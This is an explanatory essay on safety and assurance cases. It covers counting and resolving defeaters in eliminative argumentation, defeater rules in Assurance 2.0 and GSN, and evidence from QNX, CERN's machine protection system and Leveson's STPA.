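A score of 4|6 cannot be reduced to 2|3 as a fraction could, because 4|6 means that two doubts remain and 2|3 would mean that only one did.

A score of 4|6 means that the team has eliminated four of the six doubts it identified, not that the markings have a 67 per cent chance of being unambiguous. The markings might be clear even though nobody has yet tested them on typical users. A score of 0|6 would mean only that the team had not eliminated any doubts, whereas an ordinary probability of zero means that something cannot happen. A score of 6|6 would mean that the team had eliminated every doubt it had identified, but it could still have overlooked another.

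A team that wants to state a probability can put it in the claim. The 2012 report gives the example "The system is safe with 99.99% probability". The team would then identify and eliminate reasons to doubt that claim, and would still express its confidence as a count of doubts.

Engineers cannot even use the scores to compare two arguments for the same claim. In the program with four blocks, they could have listed one doubt for each route through the program instead of one for each block. The program has only two routes, so the same successful test would have scored 1|2 instead of 3|4, even though the evidence and the untested part of the program would be the same. Goodenough and colleagues themselves use this example to warn against such comparisons.

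### The trouble with counting doubts

Graydon objects that the Software Engineering Institute team turned Cohen's Baconian probability, which was a rank, into a count. Cohen had considered counting the tests a hypothesis passed but rejected the idea, partly because some variables are much better than others at exposing false hypotheses. He suggested that, for a hypothesis about birds' plumage, whether the birds are mating may matter more than how warm it is. Counting defeaters treats them all as equal, so it ignores the differences that Cohen's ordered tests allow for.

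In Graydon's example, the evidence is a software test report. One defeater is that the team tested the wrong version of the software. Another is that random memory errors corrupted the report while someone was writing it in a word processor. Eliminating either one gives a score of 1|2, although the first is a serious possibility and the second is close to absurd.

The count is also easy to inflate. Suppose the keypad team adds ten more doubts, each as remote as the memory errors, and eliminates them all. Its score rises from 4|6 to 14|16, but the team has learned nothing more about whether its users were typical. In another paper that Graydon quotes, Goodenough and colleagues reply that developers would not do this, just as they would not fill a safety case with trivial hazards to make it look better. This is optimistic, and as Graydon points out, honesty would not solve the whole problem.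 Two honest analysts can divide the same doubts differently, as with the blocks and the routes.

A better reply from the authors is that the total matters less than the residual doubt, meaning the defeaters the team has not eliminated. The same two remain in the inflated keypad case, and the program has one untested block however the engineers count.

This deals with padding but not with omission. A keypad team that never thought about untypical users or conditions would score 4|4, report no residual doubt, and look better than the team that did think about them. So counting the remaining doubts can also mislead, and a reader has to look at what the doubts are and consider what is missing.

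Graydon accepted that a count of unaddressed defeaters might prove useful, but knew of no study showing that its benefits outweighed the harm it could do by misleading people. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve numerical methods and found little evidence that any of them gave trustworthy results.

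Two of the method's inventors, Goodenough and Weinstock, have since used words instead. In a 2023 paper with Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce, they grade confidence as unknown, low, moderate or high. For a sorting routine, they suggest that inspecting and testing the code gives moderate confidence that it has no defects, and that adding a formal proof would give high confidence. These grades openly depend on engineering judgement, and whoever writes the assurance case is supposed to explain each one. In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2026), Diemert also has people express their belief in words, such as "very high".

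### Who decides what to doubt, and when to stop

This method still depends on human judgement. People must first decide which doubts to list. The three types of defeater help them look, but someone has to know that keys can bounce. A program that checks the map would find nothing wrong if nobody had listed bounce as a doubt.

Diemert and colleagues concede that listing doubts is not enough to overcome confirmation bias. The team now has to ask whether it has identified every doubt, instead of whether the subclaims fully support the top claim. They propose a further argument that the list is complete. For example, a team that has listed the ways a component can fail can argue that experienced people compiled the list using a systematic method. Some doubt will remain, and the team should report it as a risk. Rushby gives much the same answer about lists of hazards, so with either approach an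 assessor has to judge how well people searched for doubts or hazards.

People also decide when a doubt has been eliminated. In the keypad example, the authors dismiss the doubt that the review was deficient because it followed accepted practice. Someone had to judge that the accepted practice was good enough and that the reviewers had really followed it. The authors also mark the doubt about too few trials as eliminated in the map, but they do not say how many trials would be enough. A team that wants its device approved could be too easily satisfied on either point, and confirmation bias would then affect its answers even if it had listed the right doubts.

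Engineers often cannot remove a doubt completely, so Diemert and colleagues write that engineers "resolve" doubts, meaning that they reduce them to an acceptable level. This is more realistic, but it makes a count of resolved doubts even harder to interpret, because the count can include problems that are now impossible and others that are merely unlikely, with each adding one.

Finally, people have to decide when to stop, because someone can always raise another doubt. If the review followed accepted practice, they can ask whether that practice is suitable for a medical device, and if a textbook says it is, whether the textbook is up to date. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that this disturbs most people when they first encounter the method. They reply that every safety case is open to revision when new information appears, and that engineers always have to stop somewhere. Their method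 makes the decision to stop explicit so that others can review it.

The confidence map marks where its authors stopped raising doubts. In the 2015 version, which Graydon describes, "OK" marks an inference that is true by definition, and "Assumed OK" marks one where they thought raising another doubt would be unproductive. A reviewer can challenge either mark. In the keypad example, a reviewer who had worked in a hospital might ask whether accepted practice for design reviews considers people wearing gloves.

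This is an advantage over a case that ends with a test report, because the reviewer can see what the authors took for granted. The advantage depends on finding a reviewer who knows something the authors do not. The rule for stopping is close to the standard of indefeasibility in Assurance 2.0, and both depend on what the people involved find credible. Practitioners would like something firmer, and Diemert lists criteria for when to stop among the requirements for a new method of assessing confidence.

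The two approaches have also become more alike in how they build an argument. In the original form of eliminative argumentation, engineers could not support a claim with smaller claims and had to eliminate doubts instead. Diemert and colleagues dropped this restriction because engineers find it useful in practice to break a complex claim into parts that are easier to argue for.

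## Putting defeaters inside a positive argument

Engineers can use a positive argument and a list of eliminated doubts together. In their 2024 report on defeaters, Bloomfield and colleagues keep the positive argument of Assurance 2.0 and let developers and reviewers attach defeaters to any part of it. They also let a team support a claim by elimination if the team finds that more persuasive.

An exploratory defeater records a doubt about the argument. It can be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here", and the team has to resolve it before finishing the case. An exact defeater is a step in the argument that states the opposite of a claim. The team supports the claim by showing that the defeater is false. To argue by elimination that a light works, an electrician would attach the exact defeater "the light is faulty" to the claim "the light works", and then rule out each possible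 fault.

Bloomfield and colleagues advise that a defeater of a defeater should usually attack something specific in the support for the first defeater, such as a claim that the bulb is old. If the electrician just negated the first defeater, by attaching "the light is not faulty" to "the light is faulty", the argument would be back where it started.

### What happens to a doubt

In Clarissa, the prototype tool for Assurance 2.0, a defeater appears as a red oval pointing at the part of the argument it challenges. It starts as a doubt with nothing below it. Whoever investigates it can record the findings underneath in a subcase, a small argument with its own claims and evidence.

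Suppose the goods-yard team argues that the detector works on the vehicle's computer because it works on the office computer. A software engineer suspects something is wrong with this step and attaches a doubt to it. Like any unresolved defeater, the doubt leaves the claim about the vehicle's computer and everything above it unsupported. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, any probabilities assigned to those claims are also meaningless until the team resolves the doubt, though probabilities elsewhere in the argument may still be valid.

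The engineer then makes the doubt more specific by claiming that the vehicle's computer skips images when it is busy, and supports this claim with a log from a trial drive. The investigation can end in three ways.

- The team refutes the defeater. The log came from an old computer that the team has since replaced, and a test at full load shows that the new one examines every image. The original argument stands.
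- The team sustains the defeater. The computer on the vehicle really does skip one image in eight, so the team has to change the argument, the vehicle or both. It could fit a faster computer, or add a monitor that stops the vehicle whenever the detector falls behind.
- The team accepts the defeater as a residual risk. The computer skips about one image a day, and the next image arrives a tenth of a second later. The team records why it considers this tolerable.

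A sustained defeater is the hardest kind to document. Once the team has fitted a faster computer, the objection no longer applies. The team can mark the defeater as "addressed", so that the software ignores it, and add a note about the original problem. But the note describes an argument that has since changed, so later readers may struggle to follow it. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest rewriting the subcase so that it refutes the same doubt about the new design. In the goods yard, a later engineer could then see why the vehicle needs its expensive computer.

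Some doubts reveal an assumption that nobody had noticed. Bloomfield and Rushby call these assumptions "unknown knowns", a term they take from the philosopher Slavoj Žižek. For example, the goods-yard team might assume that pedestrians stand upright, and notice the assumption only when someone mentions that workers crouch to strap down pallets. Such a gap can be easier to repair than other flaws, because the team can add the assumption and its justification without changing the rest of the argument. In this example the assumption is false, so the team would also need photographs of people crouching.

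Many doubts need only a short written answer, not a subcase. A subcase is more useful when people disagree, for example when assessors raise a defeater and the developers' informal reply does not convince them. Each side can then set out its argument in full, though someone still has to judge which argument is better.

### How true, false and unsupported pass upward

Before its designers added defeaters, Clarissa needed only two values for a claim. A claim was true if the argument below it was complete, and unsupported otherwise. To refute a defeater, people have to show that a claim is false, so Bloomfield and colleagues added "false" as a third value. They also wrote rules for calculating each claim's value from the values below it.

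| Part of the case | Its value |
|---|---|
| Assumption | True |
| Claim with nothing below it | Unsupported |
| Defeater accepted as a residual risk | False |
| Claim about what was measured | True if the evidence is present, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim about what the measurement means | True if the evidence strongly favours it, false if the evidence strongly contradicts it, otherwise unsupported |
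| Claim supported by an ordinary step | True if the sideclaim and all the subclaims are true, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim supported by alternatives | True if the sideclaim and at least one subclaim are true, otherwise unsupported |
| Target of an exploratory defeater | Unchanged if the defeater is false, otherwise unsupported |
| Target of an exact defeater | False if the defeater is true, true if it is false, unsupported if it is unsupported |

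The software only works out the consequences of people's judgements, such as how strongly the evidence favours a claim.

The value for residual risks is easy to misread. Suppose the goods-yard team accepts as a residual risk that the vehicle's computer skips one image a day. The software then gives the defeater "the computer skips images" the value false so that it doesn't block the case, although the team knows it is true. A reader who took the value literally would think the team had disproved the defeater.

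When an exploratory defeater is true, its target becomes unsupported rather than false. If the computer skips images, there is good reason to doubt that the detector finds 99 pedestrians in 100, but the detector might still find them in the images it does examine. But a claim can be unsupported either because someone has confirmed a doubt about it or because nobody has investigated that doubt yet. A reader has to check the defeater's own value to know whether the team needs to change the design or start an investigation.

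The rule for ordinary steps is there to prevent a well-known logical mistake. Suppose the team divides its claim into two parts:

(the detector finds at least 99 in 100 by day) and (it finds at least 99 in 100 at night) → it finds at least 99 in 100 overall

A test then shows that the detector finds only 98 per cent of pedestrians at night, so the second subclaim is false. The overall claim may still be true. If nine in ten pedestrians appear by day, and the detector finds 99.5 per cent of those, it finds 99.35 per cent overall and the claim is true. If it found only 90 per cent at night, the overall figure would be 98.55 per cent and the claim would be false. The step guarantees the conclusion when both subclaims are true, but if one is false, the conclusion could be either true or false.

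Logicians call this mistake denying the antecedent, which means inferring "not Q" from "if P then Q" and "not P". To avoid it, Bloomfield and colleagues treat the parent claim as unsupported, rather than false, whenever a subclaim is false. Either label leaves the case unfinished, so the effect on the decision about whether to use the system is much the same. But labelling the claim false would imply that the detector has missed its target, when it may have met it.

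Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that someone could object that values pass only upward, because if the top claim rests on a bad definition of "safe", everything below it may be proving the wrong thing. They reply that no calculation can determine which part of an argument needs repair, and that the rules are meant to direct people's attention. When they published the rules, Clarissa could not yet reason with false claims.

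### The light bulb

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the rules with an electrician who has installed a new light and wants to show that it works. The positive argument is that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all OK, with the sideclaim that nothing else needs to be considered. They suppose that the electrician has good support for all four claims, so the top claim is true.

Someone then attaches an exploratory defeater to the sideclaim. The defeater is that checking these three things is not enough, because a light that works today could fail tomorrow. Its supporting subclaims are that the bulb, the switch or the wiring is OK now but will soon fail. Any one of these subclaims is enough to sustain the defeater, whereas in a positive argument every part normally has to be OK.

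The electrician tries to refute the first alternative, that the bulb is OK now but will soon wear out, by attaching the exact defeater "the bulb has a long life". This claim also rests on two alternatives, that the bulb is an LED or that its label guarantees 10,000 hours. The argument is a template for different installations, each of which needs only one of these alternatives.

In this installation the bulb is an LED. The values then pass upward as follows.

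1. "The bulb is an LED" is true, because the evidence is present.
2. "The bulb has a long life" is true, because one alternative is enough.
3. "The bulb is OK now but will soon wear out" is false, because its exact defeater is true.
4. "Checking these three things is not enough" is unsupported. One of its alternatives is false, and nobody has investigated whether the switch or the wiring will soon fail.
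5. The sideclaim that nothing else needs to be considered is unsupported, because an unresolved defeater points at it. This overrides the support it had before.
6. "The light works" is unsupported.

The electrician has refuted one part of the objection, but the objection as a whole still blocks the case. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that future failure is a valid concern and that the electrician should revise the argument. In the new version, "OK" would mean that the light works now and will keep working for a stated time under a stated pattern of use. The argument would then have one branch about the present and another about the future. Much of the defeater's subcase can move into the future branch, with "any of these will soon fail" becoming "none of these will soon fail".

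They developed the objection at this length only to show how the rules work. In practice, the electrician could have written the assumption "the light could fail in the near future", used it to sustain the defeater, and revised the case immediately. In both versions, the problem was found by someone asking how long the light would last, not by the calculation.

An exact defeater is supposed to be the opposite of its target, but the two claims in this example are not quite opposites. "The bulb has a long life" and "the bulb is OK now but will soon wear out" are both false of a bulb that never worked. Clarissa cannot check for this because it does not interpret the wording of claims, so it relies on the user to judge whether a defeater is exact and mark it. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the written justification to explain why the two claims are opposites, rewording them if necessary.

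### Whether the two forms prove different things

Logically, an eliminative argument can establish exactly what a positive one does. Take a system S with two parts, A and B. The positive argument depends on this step:

(A is fine and B is fine) → S is safe

Any statement of the form "if P then Q" means the same as "if not Q then not P", which logicians call its contrapositive. The step can therefore be rewritten:

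S is unsafe → (A is at fault or B is at fault)

Suppose a team arguing by elimination shows that neither part is at fault. If S were unsafe, one of them would be at fault, so S is not unsafe. In classical logic, where every claim is either true or false, this means S is safe.

The step is sound only if the list of parts is complete. In the positive form, the sideclaim is that A and B are the only things that matter, and in the eliminative form, it is that S cannot be unsafe in any other way. Both express the same judgement, and a person has to make it. An electrician who forgot about the power supply would go wrong with either argument, because a power cut stops the light from working even when the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all fine.

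Bloomfield and colleagues give a different account of the eliminative form. They start from the positive step and negate both sides, which gives:

(A is at fault or B is at fault) → S is unsafe

This does not follow from the positive step. It is another case of denying the antecedent, as they point out in a footnote, and is valid only if "S is safe" is equivalent to "both parts are fine". Their rule for alternatives works from the faults up to the claim that S is unsafe. One proven fault is therefore enough to sustain the defeater, but refuting both faults does not refute it, because S could still be unsafe for a reason that is not on the list. The rule therefore treats "S is unsafe" as unsupported when the team has refuted both faults.

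This result is right given what the step states, but it causes a problem for eliminative arguments. In one version of the light example, Bloomfield and colleagues attach the exact defeater "the light is faulty" to the top claim and set out to refute every possible fault. Even if the electrician refutes them all, "the light is faulty" is still unsupported under the published rule, and so is "the light works". The argument also needs a claim that a faulty light must have one of the listed faults, and a rule that makes the defeater false when this claim is true and every listed fault has been refuted.

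They come close to this in another footnote. A false value can legitimately pass upward when the subclaims together are equivalent to the parent claim, but Clarissa does not do this because it cannot detect when claims are equivalent. They recommend using an exact defeater instead. For the light, that would mean attaching the defeater "the light is not faulty" to the claim "the light is faulty". The claims that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are fine would support the defeater, so the result is the positive argument again with two negations above it.

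Elimination does not require equivalence. Suppose the goods-yard vehicle has two brakes that cannot interfere with each other, and either can stop it. A fault in one brake does not make the vehicle unsafe, so it is false that the vehicle is safe if and only if both brakes work. But a team that has ruled out faults in both brakes has still shown that the vehicle can stop.

If the two forms can prove the same thing from the same judgements, any advantage of elimination must come from its effect on people, which logic cannot determine. Bloomfield and colleagues think contrary claims can help people resist confirmation bias, and they accept that some readers find eliminative arguments more persuasive.

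### Challenges in Goal Structuring Notation

GSN users can also draw defeaters. The Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, maintains the notation and added a "dialectic extension" in 2021. The group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) describes the extension as a way to record and manage challenges, and refers to Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases.

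In the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a dashed arrow shows that a claim or piece of evidence challenges part of the argument, including a link between two claims. A cross marks anything that a challenge has defeated. Someone can then challenge the challenge, and if they succeed, the original part is valid again. The standard's guidance on the extension uses "rebuts" when a claim makes the challenge and "undercuts" when evidence does, whatever is being attacked, which may confuse readers who move between methods.

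In GSN, people decide how far a defeat spreads. The standard gives an example in which a claim rests on three others, about the product, its development process and its record in the field. If someone defeats the claim about the field record, the main claim is weaker but still valid under the standard, whereas in Clarissa it would become unsupported.

The two methods give different answers because they define a step differently. In Assurance 2.0, a step should be deductive, so the team writing it has already decided that the conclusion needs every subclaim. A GSN step can combine several reasons that each add some support, so the conclusion may survive losing one. This is closer to how people usually weigh evidence, but two experts could disagree about whether the remaining reasons are enough. The GSN standard recommends recording the rationale for such decisions in the text that accompanies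 the diagram. An Assurance 2.0 team could reach the same result by claiming from the start that two of the three reasons are enough, but it would then have to justify that claim.

### What assessors should see

After resolving its exploratory defeaters, a team must decide whether to show them to the assessors. Bloomfield and colleagues quote their colleague Shankar as saying that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". A brief is a lawyer's written case for one side of a dispute. On this view, assessors should judge the finished argument on its merits, and the objections the team considered while developing it are no longer relevant.

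There are practical reasons to agree. Old defeaters and their subcases clutter an argument that is already hard to follow. Some people think assessors should review the finished argument independently of its developers, and an assessor who starts by reading many satisfactorily answered objections may be less likely to think of new ones.

Assessors may want to know whether the developers considered opposing views, and a record of objections and the responses to them lets them check. They can also look up whether someone has already raised and answered their own doubts. Without the record, they couldn't tell from the finished argument that an objection had been raised and rejected, or why. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) acknowledges that in theory the record should not matter, since a finished argument ought to withstand any further reasonable challenge.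 It recommends keeping the record anyway, partly so that people do not have to answer the same questions again.

An example in the guidance shows why the reasons for dismissing a defeater can matter later. A team claims to have identified every threat to its system, citing a structured brainstorm whose results it recorded in a register. Someone then finds a threat that is not in the register. The team dismisses it as unrealistic in the system's operating environment, so the claim stands. If the system later moves to a different environment, the threat may become realistic, but a maintainer who has only the finished argument would not see that the claim depends on the environment.

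In the same example, the team gives a weaker answer to another objection, that a structured brainstorm is not a good way to find threats. The team answers that published standards recommend it, which is a reason to trust the method in general but does not show that this team used it well. An assessor who can see the exchange can ask who took part in the brainstorm.

Software can partly satisfy both sides. Clarissa can hide or reveal defeaters and their subcases. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group suggests that GSN users could put them in a separate argument or on a hidden layer of the diagram. Assessors could then read the finished argument and write down their own doubts before looking at the recorded defeaters. They would keep their independence and could also see how many of their doubts the developers had missed.

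A record is useful only if a later reader can understand it. *Defeater Cards* reports that several defeaters in the published literature amounted to little more than "Unless it doesn't work". It derives 16 criteria for documenting a defeater properly from a review of 46 papers, some of them about documenting and auditing AI systems. Its card has sections headed What, Why, Who, When, Where and How, which record details such as the part of the argument under challenge, the expertise of whoever raised the doubt, the conditions that trigger the problem, and the limits of the proposed solution. The card is separate from the argument diagram, which would become hard to read if it contained all this.

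They tried the card on a molecular circuit made of DNA and on a small drone. The circuit is supposed to register the order in which chemical signals arrive, but its timing drifted in laboratory experiments. The drone has to detect and avoid other aircraft when its operator cannot see it. It combines radar, cameras and radio signals from other aircraft, and its safety case rested on the assumption that several sensors would be more reliable than one. But when the sensors disagreed, the drone sometimes alternated between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. According to the card, badly calibrated sensors can make each other's errors worse.

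The drone card shows how such a record could help a reviewer, because it includes details that a short entry such as "sensor disagreement, solution proposed" would leave out. It lists radar clutter and partly hidden obstacles among the causes of the problem. The proposed solution is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which might help with glare but would do nothing about radar clutter. The card also records that the solution is not available on every drone, that some risk of missing another aircraft remains, and that the defeater is open.

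The researchers have published twelve more cards, covering seven systems. They recommend starting with systems that one team develops and another maintains, because the maintainers cannot rely on remembering why someone dismissed a doubt. This is plausible, but they have not yet run a user study. The two case studies show the format can fit very different systems, but do not measure whether reviewers who receive the cards find more errors or make better decisions. Filling in a card takes time. A team can also still pad its case with trivial doubts or leave out serious ones, which the researchers call "defeater hacking". They suggest outside assessment as one possible remedy.

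## Whether looking for defeaters finds faults that positive arguments miss

The strongest evidence from practice comes from BlackBerry QNX, which prepared six assurance cases for the same operating system between 2010 and 2016. Each one satisfied the auditors, and from 2013 the certificates covered the most demanding level of ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles. For the 2018 certification, QNX's engineers combined GSN with eliminative argumentation. Hobbs's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (2019) reports that they found more than twenty problems they had previously missed.

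Some of the problems were technical and others procedural. QNX fixed the trivial ones immediately and sent thirteen concession requests to its certification body, TÜV Rheinland, for those that needed more time. In a concession request, a company admits that it does not fully comply with a paragraph of the standard and explains how it will correct this. A company has little reason to admit to an imaginary problem, so the thirteen requests are better evidence of real problems than the total of twenty.

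### What changed at QNX

One of the problems concerned static analysis, in which a tool checks code for errors without running it. QNX requires programmers to publish the results whenever they submit a code change for review. If the tool gives a new warning, they have to justify it and get an extra approval.

The engineers who prepared the earlier cases had always asked whether programmers followed this process. The programmers said they did, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews supported their answer. In 2018 the engineers asked whether anyone could think of an occasion when they had not followed it. Some programmers then described a problem that had worried them for a while. They always published results for the first version of a change, but they did not always publish new results after making corrections that reviewers had asked for. A correction could therefore introduce a warning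 that no reviewer saw.

Hobbs gives two reasons why the new approach worked. First, it makes use of confirmation bias, because an engineer who sets out to argue that the system is unsafe will look for evidence that it is. Second, the new question gave people a chance to mention small worries. QNX's programmers would have reported a serious danger anyway, but they had no obvious way to report a minor lapse.

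The static-analysis example mainly supports the second reason. People asked "Is the process followed?" tend to describe what usually happens, so "yes" was a fair answer. If they are asked for an exception, even a single lapse is worth mentioning. In the goods yard, staff might truthfully say they clean the vehicle's camera every morning. They might remember the week the cleaning cloths ran out only if someone asked when the camera was last dirty.

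Hobbs describes two more problems. QNX sends customers a regular document about bugs that could affect safety, and its engineers deliberately doubted that the document was complete, accurate and on time. They found that it was sometimes late, so managers now check its timing every quarter. The engineers also doubted the company's fault injection tests, which introduce errors to see how the system responds. The tests turned out not to represent the random errors that occur in real use, and QNX has started to make them more realistic.

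QNX had written each earlier argument twice, once in GSN for the auditors and once as a Bayesian belief network for its own safety engineers. The network attaches probabilities to claims and evidence, so the engineers could record how much they doubted each one. They still missed the problems, so being able to record doubt was apparently less useful than having to give reasons for it.

This is one company's account of its own work. Nobody prepared another conventional case in 2018 for comparison, so we don't know what that would have found. Some of the problems may have appeared since 2016. Any new method might also have made the engineers look harder at an argument they had already written six times. Hobbs does not rank the problems by severity, and concedes that ordinary audits could have found all three of the published examples, although QNX had not found them in years of audits.

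### A case for the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, sends two beams of particles in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring. A single beam has as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots, and could badly damage the machine if it went off course. About 4,000 monitors detect escaping particles. If something goes wrong, the machine protection system has 400 microseconds to divert the beams into a block of graphite.

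Three engineers from the Canadian safety company Critical Systems Labs and a doctoral student wrote an eliminative assurance case for this system. Millet, Diemert and colleagues described it in 2023 in *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*. Its diagram has just over 500 boxes, including 105 defeaters, and took about 92 working days to prepare.

One claim is that an order to remove the beams takes at most 100 microseconds to reach the equipment that diverts them. A defeater is that damage to the connection could block the order. The design addresses this by having the connection carry a continuous signal that permits operation. If someone cuts the cable, the signal stops and the system removes the beams.

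Millet and colleagues wrote that ten of the defeaters exposed unmitigated risks, which CERN's experts had confirmed. A follow-up study by Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025), *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, describes the same ten more cautiously, as doubts that the available public documents did not detail. The team worked from published papers and reports, and CERN's engineers could have dealt with a risk without describing their solution there.

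The team sorted its defeaters by how well the documents addressed them, and three senior CERN experts then reviewed the list.

| How the team classified the defeater | Before CERN's review | After CERN's review |
|---|---|---|
| The risk remains | 9 | 7 |
| The documents do not explore it | 6 | 3 |
| The documents address it without giving details | 24 | 14 |
| The documents explain it, but the safeguards are not simple or obvious | 50 | 57 |
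| The documents explain it and its safeguards precisely | 13 | 23 |
| It is not relevant | 3 | 1 |

The first two rows contained 15 defeaters before the review and ten afterwards, because the experts pointed to safeguards for the other five. A further 94 defeaters described concerns CERN already knew about, which is unsurprising for a machine already in operation.

Viger and colleagues also calculated how many of the relevant doubts the team had found. The experts agreed with all 102 that the team had called relevant. They added six more, two of which the team had listed but dismissed:

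102 / (102 + 6) = 0.94

This figure looks better than it is, because the experts reviewed the team's list rather than writing their own, and because the total of 108 includes only doubts that somebody had thought of. A danger that everyone overlooked would not lower the figure. CERN's reviewers also co-wrote the study.

Viger and colleagues call the cost of the assurance case negligible, comparing the 92 days with the ten years it took to build the collider and the roughly $200 million they estimate CERN spent on the protection system. That is fair, but they did not compare the case with other methods, and an engineer choosing a method would want to know what the same four people could have found in 92 days by writing a positive argument.

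Their account does suggest that defeaters can help a team find dependencies between branches of the argument, which different people wrote about different parts of the system. In one branch, the team claimed that special absorbers would safely stop stray particles. The absorbers can take the heat of a normal beam, but they do not control how densely the particles are packed. A defeater about abnormal beams led the team to another branch, which covered how the monitors check the beam. The team found six places where one branch depended on another, all in parts of the argument that answered a defeater.

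A positive argument could have included the same dependency as a sideclaim that the beam has normal density. Without a comparison, nobody can say whether someone writing a positive argument would have thought to include it.

### Seven industrial systems

In 2020, Diemert and Joyce, who also work at Critical Systems Labs, published an account of using eliminative argumentation on seven industrial systems. According to a summary by Viger and colleagues, the four cases for road vehicles had between 149 and 513 boxes, the two for railways had 40 and 95, and the one for an industrial control system had 14. Engineers can therefore use the method on cases of very different sizes.

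Diemert and Joyce reported that the method increased confidence in the cases and helped independent assessors. But they presented their lessons informally and did not publish the complete cases or full details of how they developed them, so outsiders can't check which faults the method found or whether it was worth the effort. A misleading case can also increase confidence, so the reported increase doesn't by itself show that the cases were sound. Critical Systems Labs uses the method in its business and makes the software for drawing the diagrams, so it has a commercial interest in good results.

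Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, and 12 of them had used defeaters. This shows that people find the method usable, but it does not measure how many faults they would have missed without it.

### Experiments on bias

No published experiment seems to have directly compared how many faults people find with positive and eliminative arguments. It also seems that no one has planted factual errors in a safety case and measured how many reviewers find them with each approach. The nearest research addresses narrower questions.

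At a British safety symposium in 2016, Hobbs presented an experiment on whether the notation people use for a safety argument affects its structure. The later QNX report cites this work as some evidence that GSN leads to confirmation bias. But an effect on structure would not show that people find more faults with one notation than another, because two people could structure an argument differently and still overlook the same fault.

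Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, doubts that bias has much effect on trained assessors. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a mailing-list reply to Nancy Leveson, Ladkin (2014) cites a study as establishing that confirmation bias played no role in people's ability to detect logical fallacies. In another message in that discussion, he adds that in decades of teaching logic he had seen no systematic effect once students had learned the subject.

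Even if this is right, it leaves the main problem unsolved. A reader can find a logical fallacy from the text alone, but not a factual error like the Nimrod safety case's false statement about when a duct was hot. Confirmation bias might have little effect on how people follow an argument but a large effect on whether they check its premises.

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the value of safety cases in general "poor" and explain why better evidence is hard to get. Assurance is expensive, so managers are unlikely to pay two teams to assure the same system. Comparing different projects is cheaper, but the systems, staff and conditions all vary, and any of these could explain the result. Companies also keep most of their safety cases confidential.

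Habli and colleagues think researchers should develop competing explanations, including unfavourable ones, of how safety cases affect what engineers do, and choose studies that could distinguish between them. The QNX report suggests one such explanation, that searching for defeaters works by getting people to reveal what they already know. If so, the method should help less in a team that already discusses minor problems freely.

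### Leveson's alternative

Leveson thinks engineers should stop basing certification on arguments for safety. In the slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson says people can always find a way to argue that a system is safe, even if it isn't. Because arguing for safety invites confirmation bias, Leveson wants engineers to search for ways the system could become unsafe, starting early enough to change the design.

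Leveson proposes a form of hazard analysis called System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first draw a model of who or what controls the system and what feedback each controller receives. They then identify the limits on behaviour that would prevent an accident, and look for situations in which the system could break them. In the goods yard, one limit would be that the vehicle must never move towards a person who is too close for it to stop. Analysts might find that a supervisor can restart the vehicle remotely while someone is crouching behind it, even when the detector, the brakes and the radio link are all working as designed.

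Leveson reports that an analysis of an American missile defence system found so many ways the system could launch by accident that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component was doing what its designers intended. This result is more dramatic than QNX's, but it too was reported by an advocate of the method.

Leveson also compared STPA with fault tree analysis on a Japanese cargo spacecraft, and found that STPA identified causes of accidents that the fault trees missed. A fault tree starts with an accident and works backwards to the failures that could cause it, so analysts using either method are looking for ways things could go wrong. The difference in results therefore suggests that this is not enough, and that people also need guidance on where to look. STPA directs them to feedback that is missing, late or wrong.

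Leveson's criticism of safety cases is sometimes too strong. Her slides claim that the Nimrod investigation mainly blamed the accident on the use of safety cases. In fact, Haddon-Cave, who led the investigation, blamed a badly prepared safety case and poor management, among other things, and recommended keeping safety cases.

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil and gas after the Piper Alpha disaster, replies in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that Leveson gives no source for this and that North Sea data do not support it. He agrees that there are few rigorous studies. Major accidents are rare and have many causes, so it is hard to tell how far safety cases prevent them.

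Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a problem, and thinks the answer is a capable regulator who challenges each case rigorously. He also says prescriptive rules have a similar weakness, because they assume that anyone who follows them will be safe. He cites a 2003 review of the British offshore regime, which found good support for the view that the regime had improved how companies identify hazards. For some companies, writing a safety case was the first time they had examined their operations so systematically. The review covered perceived benefits, so it is weak evidence about accidents, but it suggests that preparing a safety case can lead people to look for danger.

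### The form of argument or the hostile question

QNX could have found most of what it did just by asking the programmers for an example of the process going wrong. An auditor with no knowledge of eliminative argumentation could have asked for one, and so could engineers writing a positive argument, before they accepted the claim that programmers followed the process.

Engineers can also often reword a defeater as a claim, as came up in interviews by Diemert and colleagues. For example, the defeater "programmers skip static analysis on corrected code" becomes the claim "programmers publish static analysis results for every version". A positive argument containing this claim would have exposed the problem as soon as someone looked for the evidence. But whoever wrote the claim would first have had to think of corrected code, and at QNX the programmers were the ones who knew about that.

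Eliminative argumentation still has an advantage, because anyone using it has to look for doubts, even about claims that seem too routine to question. Nobody asked the question this way during the six earlier certifications, although nothing prevented them.

Someone writing a safety case could fill in all the defeaters without consulting anyone, including the programmers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, and recommends that developers have opponents whose goal is to find gaps. An opponent or a programmer with a long-standing worry has less reason than the writer to settle for doubts that are easy to answer.

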